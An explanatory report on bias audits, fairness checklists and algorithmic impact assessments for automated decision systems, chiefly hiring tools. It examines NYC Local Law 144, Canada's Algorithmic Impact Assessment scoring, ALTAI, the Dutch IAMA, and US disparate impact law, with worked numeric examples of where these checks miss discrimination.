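# Bias audits and checklists for fairness and accessibility: what they test and where they miss discrimination

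## What bias audits and fairness checklists are

A bias audit measures how software's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people, such as women and men or Black and white job applicants. A fairness checklist is a list of questions or tasks for a team to work through, while it builds or buys the software, to address possible unfair effects. Employers, public agencies and their suppliers use both to show that an automated decision system treats people fairly, but a system can pass either one and still put a group at a disadvantage.

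An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or that scores, ranks or flags people for someone who decides. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, written for federal departments, covers software that replaces or assists human judgment, even if an officer makes the final decision. Its examples include a tool that screens résumés and selects the top candidates for interview, and a tool that reviews benefits applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer. It excludes a program that only checks whether an applicant has turned 18, the age set by a regulation. Software that doesn't use machine learning can still qualify, including programs that apply rules staff wrote by hand.

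### Why audit software at all

Bias audits developed from experiments on people. In *AI Auditing*, a 2026 university lecture, Head and Metaxa trace them to the 1940s, when activists began visiting housing providers to check whether the providers treated people of colour equally. Later researchers sent applications by post instead of using actors. In a well-known 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago and varied the name on the résumé. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than applicants with Black-sounding names.

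Human recruiters also discriminate, so they are not a neutral baseline for judging the software that replaces them. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, from the US think tank Brookings, cites a 2017 meta-analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years and a modest decline for Latinos. Software is also easier to test than a recruiter. A recruiter who has read a résumé cannot read it afresh with another name at the top, but an auditor can run software on the same résumé a thousand times, changing one detail per run, and repeat the test after the next update.

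Brookings says algorithms can reduce bias if people build and use them carefully. But when it wrote, nobody had systematically studied what hiring algorithms do in practice, because vendors keep them proprietary. Brookings also worries about scale, since a prejudiced manager harms the people who apply to one office, while hiring algorithms cumulatively affect tens of millions of people.

### Checklist, impact assessment, audit

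People use these terms loosely, especially "audit." The work differs in who does it, when they do it, and what it produces.

The team that designs or buys a system fills in the checklist while it can still change the design. Madaio, Stark and colleagues explain in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* that organisations write checklists because their published principles on AI ethics are too abstract to act on. The same group's *AI Fairness Checklist* directs teams to consider the demographic groups that a system's stakeholders represent, and warns that teams that consider each group separately may overlook harm to people who belong to several. The result is a set of answers and a list of things to do, with no measurements unless someone makes them.

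An impact assessment is a documented review of whom a system may harm and what its owner is doing about it. Law or government policy often requires public bodies to complete one. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, then publishes the final result. The score from the answers places the system on one of four levels, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and the level determines which safeguards the department must apply. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points has its raw risk score reduced by 15%. Under the instructions, a team that does not know an answer selects the option with the lowest score, which makes the system look safer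 if the question is about risk.

A bias audit is a quantitative test. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), from the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes it as narrowly targeted at one hypothesis, for instance that a system's decisions differ by race. An audit that finds no difference by gender therefore doesn't show whether the system treats disabled people differently. Auditors usually test a system already in use and compare its inputs with its outputs. The institute distinguishes this from a regulatory inspection, which covers the whole system, including the organisation and the people around it. When the report came out, most published bias audits had been done voluntarily by researchers and journalists. Some laws now require them. New York City's Local Law 144, as the Ada Lovelace Institute explains, requires employers to commission an independent audit of their automated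 hiring tools and publish the results.

### Who carries out the audit

Developers can audit their own systems. They have the code and the data, and they can fix a fault before it hurts anyone, but outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Amazon discovered that its résumé-analysis tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down, but did not tell the public. Brookings notes that the public found out a few years later from an investigative reporter at Reuters. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) add in *Outsider Oversight* that internal auditors sometimes focus on the problems that are easiest for them to measure.

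A company can also pay an outsider to audit it, but the quality of these audits varies enormously. Brookings compares audits of two hiring software vendors, both of which could truthfully say that an outside auditor had examined them. The consultancy ORCAA examined HireVue's documentation for a single assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders, but did not analyse HireVue's data independently or test its models directly. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and put the audit document behind a nondisclosure agreement. A team at Northeastern University audited the other vendor, pymetrics, in 2020. Wilson, who led the team, writes in *Algorithm Audits* that it received source code, documentation and representative datasets, did not tell pymetrics in advance what it would test, and kept the right to publish. The team checked whether the code applied the four-fifths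 rule, the US rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact in hiring, and whether someone could evade the check with malicious inputs. Even so, the published results gave no bias statistics for finished models.

Unlike hired auditors, regulators may have legal powers to demand access, but they often lack staff. Raji and colleagues point to a 2022 US bill that called for 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, to address this shortage.

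Journalists and researchers often audit systems without the owner's consent. In the Gender Shades study, Buolamwini and Gebru ran photographs of people with a wide range of skin types through commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and found that the products misclassified darker-skinned women most often. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, the Ada Lovelace Institute reports, all three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7% and 30.4%. Such auditors don't answer to the company, but they can usually see only a system's inputs and outputs.

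The usual labels for these arrangements are unreliable. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies audits by the auditor's contractual relationship with the developer. First-party audits are done inside the developer, second-party audits by its contractors, and third-party audits by people who have no contract with it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts journalists and non-profits as third parties if the audited organisation has not hired them. Raji and colleagues observe that work by journalists and academics is not conventionally considered auditing at all, while some people call a consultant on the company's payroll a third party. Because a vendor's "independent third-party audit" may be any of these, knowing who paid for it, what the auditors had access to and who decided on publication is more useful than knowing the label.

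### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and proxies

US law recognises two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) analyses 15 US enforcement actions over algorithms, two of which show the difference between disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against discrimination at work, alleged that iTutor's recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. If so, the software explicitly used age and sex to reject applicants. Rental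 applicants in Massachusetts alleged that SafeRent's tenant-screening program had a disparate impact on low-income Black and Hispanic applicants, a claim that requires no proof of intent. Both cases ended in settlements.

An audit that only measures a statistical gap covers just the first step of a disparate impact case. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), the plaintiff first presents evidence of the disparity, and the firm may then justify its practice as serving a legitimate goal. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the goal equally well with less disparate impact. European law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination, which, as *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) explains, covers practices that look neutral but in effect disadvantage people of, for example, a certain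 ethnicity or gender.

The legal weight of a gap between groups is now in dispute in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), published by Courthouse News. The office argued that liability should cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. By October a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The opinion is not a court ruling, and it does not change how an audit calculates a gap.

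Many developers try to avoid discrimination by withholding race and sex from the software. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls it ineffective because other features, known as proxies, carry the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as proxies, and separates simple proxies, where one feature is enough to reveal the trait, from complex ones, where several features reveal it only in combination. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a lender that rejects applicants for having attended a particular high school.

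*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose system has no data on skin colour but learns that people from one postcode tend to default. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 800 of 1,000 minority applicants live in that postcode, compared with 200 of 1,000 majority applicants. The system rejects half of the applicants from the postcode and a tenth of everyone else, regardless of group. It therefore rejects 420 minority applicants (400 from the postcode and 20 from elsewhere) and 180 majority applicants (100 and 80). The rejection rates are 42% for the minority and 18% for the majority, even though two neighbours from different groups face the same odds.

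Such a result can be accidental or deliberate. A company that wants to exclude an ethnic group can use postcodes to do it, a tactic that *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* calls masking. The output may look the same in both cases, so an auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell them apart. Deleting every proxy also has a drawback, because the postcode may help to predict default. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who argue that withholding such variables often removes information that is justifiably relevant to the decision.

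### The four cells of a confusion matrix

The postcode example counts only who got rejected. It leaves out whether the rejections were correct. To count mistakes, auditors use a confusion matrix, a table that sets what the system decided against what was true. Suppose that a welfare agency's software checks 1,000 benefit claims, of which 100 really are irregular:

| | Claim is irregular | Claim is in order | Total |
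|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 160 |
| Not flagged | 30 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people with valid claims whom the system flags. Here it is 90 out of 900, or 10%. But those 90 people also account for more than half of the 160 flags. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the system look better, which gives an agency a reason to report that one.

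"Positive" means only that the system selected the person. A false positive in fraud detection harms the person wrongly flagged. When a hiring screen selects candidates to advance, the people harmed are the false negatives, good candidates who never get an interview.

To look for bias, an auditor fills in one such table per group and compares them. Some comparisons, such as the impact ratio, need only the totals at the right, which show how many people in each group the system selected. Fairness metrics based on errors also need the two columns, so someone has to establish the truth about each case. The truth often stays unknown for a rejected applicant or a claim that no one investigated.

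### What counts as missed discrimination

A checklist, impact assessment or audit "misses" discrimination when it raises no alarm about a system but other evidence indicates that the system put a protected group at a disadvantage. This applies whether the check was done badly or tested for something else. Because "discrimination" is used broadly here and the evidence for it ranges from a spreadsheet to a legal judgment, every case needs one of four labels.

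A measured disparity is a gap that someone has calculated. It may be lawful if the owner can justify the practice. Equal numbers do not rule out disparate treatment, so the Northeastern team checked separately whether pymetrics used demographic data to train its models. A regulator's finding is a conclusion that an authority reached after investigating. An allegation is a claim that a plaintiff or an agency has not yet proved, and a settlement alone does not prove it. A court ruling must decide whether discrimination occurred. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the software company Workday must answer claims that its product unlawfully screened out job applicants. The case continues, and the claims remain allegations.

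The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested vendors' face recognition products for years, but Raji and colleagues write that it did not measure demographic differences before 2019. When it did, it found that the systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

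## Deciding which systems and groups the audit must cover

An audit can find a gap only in the systems chosen for audit and only between the groups chosen for comparison. When a law requires the audit, its definitions determine much of that choice, and each employer applies them to its own software. New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest record of this in practice. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial products and publication of those audits.

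### Which tools Local Law 144 covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which wrote the detailed rules, began enforcing the law in July 2023. The law covers a tool only if it meets every part of the definition, and each part excludes some tools.

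New York's law covers a tool only if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. Under the regulations, a computer must at least partly determine which inputs to use and how much weight to give each. The law therefore excludes software that follows rules staff wrote by hand, although Canada's federal directive covers it. If a programmer had typed in the age limits that the EEOC alleged in the iTutor case, the software would not have needed an audit in New York.

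The tool must also produce a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. The rules exempt software that only translates or transcribes, for instance by turning a recorded interview into text. If transcription software makes more mistakes with some accents than others, those mistakes reach whoever reads the transcript, but the rules don't require anyone to audit the software.

Finally, the output must "substantially assist or replace" the employer's own judgment. *The Rules of the City of New York* limit this to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision. Suppose an employer ranks its finalists on a software score, an interview and a work sample. If the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, the employer needs an audit. If each counts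 for a third, it doesn't, because the score no longer outweighs either of the others, though a biased score would still push people down the ranking. An employer that uses the score alone to decide who gets an interview also needs an audit. Outsiders usually can't see how the score is weighted, so they can't tell whether the law applies.

Coverage also depends on who is being screened and for what. According to the city's published answers to employers' questions, the law protects only employees being considered for promotion and people who have applied for a specific position. An employer needs no audit for software that searches a bank of résumés or picks whom to invite to apply, and the people it never picks don't appear in any selection rate. Software that helps decide firings or pay needs no audit either, because the law covers only hiring and promotion. The job must also have a link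 to the city, such as an office there where the employee works at least part of the time, unless an employment agency based in the city is using the tool.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. They concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime and does not clearly define key terms.

### Which groups the auditor compares

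Local Law 144 takes its groups from the EEO-1, a form on which US employers have reported the makeup of their workforce to the EEOC. The auditor compares the sexes, then racial and ethnic groups, then combinations of the two, such as Black women and Hispanic men. The required comparisons do not include age or disability. Wright and colleagues call these tests "disparate impact audits" rather than "bias audits" because the tests measure one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups.

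An audit that omits age can miss discrimination against older applicants. Suppose that a machine-learning tool behaves as the EEOC alleged iTutor's software did. Of 1,000 women and 1,000 men who apply, 100 of each are over the age limit. The tool rejects all 200 and advances half of everyone else. It therefore selects 450 women and 450 men, or 45% of each, and the audit shows equal selection rates for the sexes. The selection rate for the older applicants is zero, but the law doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

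Comparing combinations of sex and race catches disparities that comparing each separately would miss. In a worked example in the city's rules, a résumé screener selects women almost as often as men, with an impact ratio of 0.979 (a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group). Among racial groups, the lowest ratio is 0.84. When the auditor splits those groups by sex, Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, just below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

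However, an auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Native American women are 17 of the 2,571 applicants in the example, or 0.7%, so the auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8. The statistical reason for the exemption is that one selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. If the tool had selected one more of the 17, their ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves. The example also leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race, and the employer has to publish only how many there were.

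### Publication without a pass mark

Before using a tool, the employer must post a summary of the tool's latest audit, or a link to one, on the employment section of its website. The summary includes the audit's date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each group. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all this information online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

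Employers must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Applicants may ask for another selection process, but the rules don't require employers to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, overstates this as a right to opt out.

The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, hold a financial interest in either company, or have helped to build or distribute the tool. But the city does not approve auditors or set a minimum impact ratio, and the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, according to the city's published answers. In another worked example in the rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of the highest-scoring groups. The impact ratio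 is 0.33. An employer that published this table and gave the required notices could go on using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

An employer that complies with Local Law 144 might still be breaking other laws. Federal, state and city law all prohibit discrimination at work, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection refers complaints about it to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of the audit results, but others decide whether to act on them.

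Employers can be fined for missing audits and notices, but not for bad results. A first violation costs an employer $500 at most. Later ones cost at least $500 and can reach $1,500 apiece, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000 for the missing audit: $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29.

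### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices for applicants from 13 (3.3%). If most large employers use screening software, the investigators should have found many more audits on their websites.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may use no such software, may use it but have decided that the definition doesn't apply, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which is true, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". It arises because the law lets employers decide that they are outside its scope without telling anyone or giving a reason.

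Employers also have a motive to decide that way. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the study, explains that a published audit showing a disparity could attract lawsuits, so lawyers may advise clients that not complying is safer. The researchers inferred that employers are more likely to post favourable audits and withhold the rest. Nobody has seen the withheld audits to confirm this, but it is a good reason not to treat the posted ones as a fair sample of hiring software in New York.

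Self-selection occurs in government as well as among private employers. The city relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, as City & State (2026) noted in covering a state audit. If an agency doesn't report a tool, it will be missing from the inventory, however carefully the city reviews the listed tools.

### What the state comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in report 2024-N-6, published in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances.

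Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the 17 potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The department has not confirmed them. The source of the 32 companies matters more for scope. The department took them from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified companies with published audits. Both reviews therefore covered only companies that had posted something, so comparing one with 17 gives no information about the far larger number that had posted nothing.

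The department had mostly waited for complaints, which were unlikely to reach it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, 75% of their calls were misrouted, DLA Piper reports. In one case the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer. The department's staff had an enforcement workbook and could consult the city's technology office, but used neither in their reviews.

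In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had done little to look for violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising among other things to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up ways to find violations nobody had complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations in the Comptroller's report, so employers who post nothing will go unexamined.

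The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale. Levine has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and the firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. It is less clear whether these changes have affected enforcement of Local Law 144. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, writes that the department has issued its first fines under the law since January, but does not name any employer that paid one or give the amounts.

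### What other laws require

Other governments have drawn the boundaries differently, and in the EU and Colorado the main duties do not apply yet. The EU's AI Act classes software used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as high-risk. The employment uses it covers include targeted job advertising and dismissal decisions, both of which Local Law 144 leaves out. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

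The delay covers the first three sections of the act's Chapter III, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. They include Article 10, which will oblige developers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. The article doesn't prescribe a metric or require anyone to publish selection rates by group. Checking for bias may become easier because the Omnibus widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect it, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

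Colorado has retreated further. Its 2024 AI act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and users of high-risk systems, and required annual impact assessments. On 14 May 2026, less than two months before the act was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law removes the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that it also drops the annual assessments, leaving duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

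The new Colorado law applies to software used in "consequential decisions". Much of it concerns adverse outcomes, such as a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service. A rejected applicant may therefore learn that software contributed to the decision, but a notice to one person can't reveal a gap between groups. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

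Illinois and California already have rules in force, but neither state requires a bias audit. The lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain that since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions. It also prohibits discriminatory uses of AI, including in recruitment, discipline and dismissal. The ban covers AI that has a discriminatory effect and specifically forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. The detailed regulations are still unsettled. Nelson Mullins (2026) reported in June that the state had postponed the hearing on its draft.

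California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. This is much broader than New York's test, since a score can help without outweighing every other criterion. California's law also protects people on grounds such as age and disability.

New York City requires published statistics but covers few tools and groups, while Illinois and California cover far more but let employers decide whether to measure anything. An older applicant ranked lower because of a minor software score has a better claim to protection in California than in New York City, but may find no published figures to support it in either place.

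### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Publishing a low impact ratio puts pressure on an employer mainly because someone might sue over it. The US federal government is now trying to narrow the grounds for such lawsuits. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines resulted from a request by the EEOC's own chair, Andrea Lucas.

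The government mainly argues that the guidelines push employers to discriminate. The Justice Department says an employer could be liable under them for unequal hiring outcomes regardless of its likely intent. An employer that sees a low ratio for one racial group therefore has a reason to adjust its selections by race until the ratio rises, even though treating applicants differently by race is illegal.

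The opinion would also make disparate impact claims easier to defeat. According to the summary in CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an employer would only need to show that its practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. A vendor of screening software could try to use both points.

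In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including New York, California and Illinois, replied in the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call disparate impact liability a longstanding and constitutional tool, and argue that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite laws that Congress passed. They also describe the liability more narrowly than the Justice Department does, saying that the law forbids unjustified impacts, where a practice harms a group unnecessarily even though less harmful options are available. On that reading, an employer with a low ratio could defend its practice or switch to a less harmful one, without hiring by race.

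The states' account fits the three-step test that US courts apply, in which showing a disparity is only the first step. The federal worry is harder to dismiss as an account of how employers behave, because a nervous employer may prefer changing its numbers to defending them in court. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, or remove private and state-law claims. For now, a New York applicant can still sue over a published ratio, but has less reason to expect help from the EEOC.

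Federal changes could also affect which groups New York's auditors compare. The city modelled its calculations on the EEOC guidelines that the Justice Department rejects, but it wrote the formula into its own rules, so the formula would still apply if the guidelines were withdrawn. The groups, however, are defined in the city's law as the categories that employers must report under a federal regulation, and in December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end that reporting (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*). An employer could now argue that the definition no longer refers to anything, and the city could answer that it adopted the categories as they stood in 2021. Listing the groups in the city's own law would settle the matter, and the council could add age and disability at the same time.

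## Working through a fairness checklist

An employer can use a fairness checklist long before it has a tool to audit, while the project is still an idea and easy to drop. The AI Fairness Checklist by Madaio and colleagues has six stages that follow a product's life: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. For each stage, it gives examples of meetings where a team could go through the items, such as design reviews and go/no-go discussions.

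Most earlier checklists consisted of yes-or-no questions, a format that Madaio and colleagues criticise for making hard decisions look like simple compliance. Under their own checklist, the team has to define, scrutinise or revise something and often document its decision. These items are open-ended, so the answers can range from serious to worthless.

### One hiring tool, six stages

Suppose a supermarket chain is building software that scores applications for warehouse jobs and sends the highest-scoring ones to recruiters. The checklist items below are real, but the chain's answers are invented.

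When envisioning the system, the team considers whether any stakeholders would prefer that it not be built, and what they would like instead. A good answer identifies the people consulted and their objections. The chain might record that it spoke to 15 recent applicants over 50, that several objected to losing points for gaps in their work history, and that it dropped the feature. "Stakeholders were supportive" is an empty answer, especially if the stakeholders were the recruiters whose time the tool saves. Madaio and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in predictive policing, where a researcher might ask the police for feedback but not the communities most affected.

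At the define stage, the team chooses its fairness criteria, how it will assess them and how much deviation it will accept. The chain could require an impact ratio of at least 0.9 between women and men, and between applicants over and under 40, and specify which data it will use. A criterion such as "the tool must treat all applicants fairly" is too vague to test. The team should write its criteria down before anyone sees a result, since a team that sets its threshold afterwards can choose one the tool already meets. The checklist sets no thresholds, so a team could also choose 0.6. The researchers left thresholds out because practitioners had warned them that fixed targets are easy to game.

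If the prototype meets both ratios, the team should still run user tests with a diverse group of people and break the results down by group. The checklist asks for this "even if the system satisfies the fairness criteria", because the criteria may not cover every harm. The chain might watch 40 people apply and discover that the software doesn't recognise foreign forklift licences, so immigrants lose points. Comparing sexes and age groups would probably never have revealed this. A report that colleagues tried the tool and had no problems would be an empty answer, because the company has already hired them. Unfortunately, the checklist lists "dogfooding", where a company's staff use their own product, as one way to do the test.

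At the build stage, the team assesses the criteria again on the production system and considers how its development environment differs from the place where people will use the tool. If the chain developed its tool on applications for shop jobs, it should repeat the calculation on warehouse applications. The impact ratio for women might fall from 0.93 to 0.84, which the chain would miss if it only wrote "See prototype results" on the checklist. Once it knows about the drop, it must revise the tool or, if it can't, document why and consider abandoning it.

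Before launch, the team sets up a process for deciding when to roll the system back or shut it down. A promise to "take appropriate action" doesn't specify who acts or when. The chain could authorize its head of recruitment to switch off the tool if a monthly impact ratio falls below 0.8, and have recruiters read the applications themselves while it is off.

In the last stage, evolve, the team monitors the fairness criteria while the tool is in use. A good answer is a dated list of monthly ratios that names the analyst who calculated them and describes what the chain did about the dip in March. An empty answer is "We monitor fairness continuously", with no figures. Many teams would struggle at this stage. Participants in the study behind the checklist typically said that their teams tracked revenue, speed or user adoption after launch but not fairness, even if they had tested for it before.

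Madaio and colleagues state that completing the items "will not guarantee fairness". The supermarket chain, for example, would miss a gap between Black and white applicants despite all its good answers, because it never chose to compare the two groups.

### Three official assessments

Public bodies often use official questionnaires that cover much more than fairness. Three well-known ones come from Canada's federal government, an expert group set up by the European Commission, and the Netherlands.

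Federal departments in Canada that automate decisions must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current description of the tool dates from 28 May 2026. The directive that requires the assessment changed in June 2025 after its fourth review, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The European list is the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), which organisations use to assess themselves. The group presented the final version on 17 July 2020 (Wahl, 2020, *AI High-Level Expert Group Publishes Ethics Checklist*). It replaced a pilot version from 2019.

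The Dutch instrument is the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (IAMA), Dutch for "impact assessment human rights and algorithms". Version 2, by Gerards, Muis and colleagues, replaced the 2021 version in February 2026. Organisations don't need to redo assessments they completed on the old form.

#### What they cover on equality

Canadian departments have to describe how the algorithm uses protected characteristics and how well the system performs for clients with different and overlapping identities. They also describe their processes for keeping the data representative and unbiased.

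The fifth of ALTAI's seven headings is "Diversity, Non-discrimination and Fairness". AI4Europe's *Ethics Assessment Tools ALTAI* lists avoiding unfair bias, accessibility and universal design as the topics under this heading. The first question on bias in the 2019 pilot version, reproduced in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, is whether the team has established a strategy to avoid unfair bias. A team whose strategy doesn't work can truthfully answer yes. The pilot version also stated that complying with the list "is not evidence of legal compliance".

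The IAMA goes furthest into discrimination law. It includes open questions about the assumptions and bias in an algorithm's rules and input data, and about whether the training data represent the setting where it will be used. Later the team must determine whether the algorithm makes a direct or indirect distinction between people that falls under equal treatment law. If the supermarket's tool deducted points for career gaps, and more women than men had them, a Dutch team couldn't just describe a strategy and would have to examine this as possible indirect discrimination.

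#### How Canada's points set a level

Canada's risk questions are worth up to 169 points in six areas:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The system's score as a percentage of the maximum determines its level. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

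Suppose a department's system scores 90 out of 169 points. That is 53%, which puts the system in Level III. If the department also earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the 15% reduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. The department has then lowered its own obligations by describing its precautions, some of which are processes that may not work.

Not knowing the answers can have the same effect. If the same department didn't know the answers to questions that should have added six points, its total would be 84, just under 50%, which also means Level II.

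Adding up the points also dilutes bad answers about equality. When a department admits its system works less well for some groups, the points for that answer go into a total that also reflects privacy, the type of decision and the reasons for automating it. If the rest of the project looks harmless, the system can stay in Level I, which allows up to 42 points.

The level determines how closely others review the system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system used in handling claims, completed on an older form, show a raw score of 30 and Level I. Level I did not require the department to arrange a peer review, notify clients, or carry out Gender-based Analysis Plus, the government's method for studying how a policy affects different groups. Those checks might have revealed that some answers in the assessment were wrong, but they were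 optional because of the level those same answers produced.

At every level, departments must test and monitor outcomes, give people a way to challenge decisions, and publish the completed assessment, which lets outsiders compare the answers with what they know about the system. Departments should also be ready to provide documentary evidence for their answers on request. Canadian departments explain the system's design on the form but don't have to include selection rates, which New York City's employers publish. Those employers don't have to explain how they designed or chose the tool.

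#### What follows from a bad answer

In Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a bad answer adds points, and enough points bring stricter requirements, but there is no failing score. ALTAI is a self-evaluation tool, so the organisation that gives a bad answer also decides what to do about it.

In the IAMA, a group of four to seven people, including a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, discusses the questions over several sessions and writes down its reasoning instead of assigning points. If the algorithm would interfere with a fundamental right, the team may have to judge whether the interference is serious, medium or light. It then decides whether using the algorithm is reasonable, given how well it is likely to work and what alternatives exist. If using it is not reasonable, the team must stop and start planning again.

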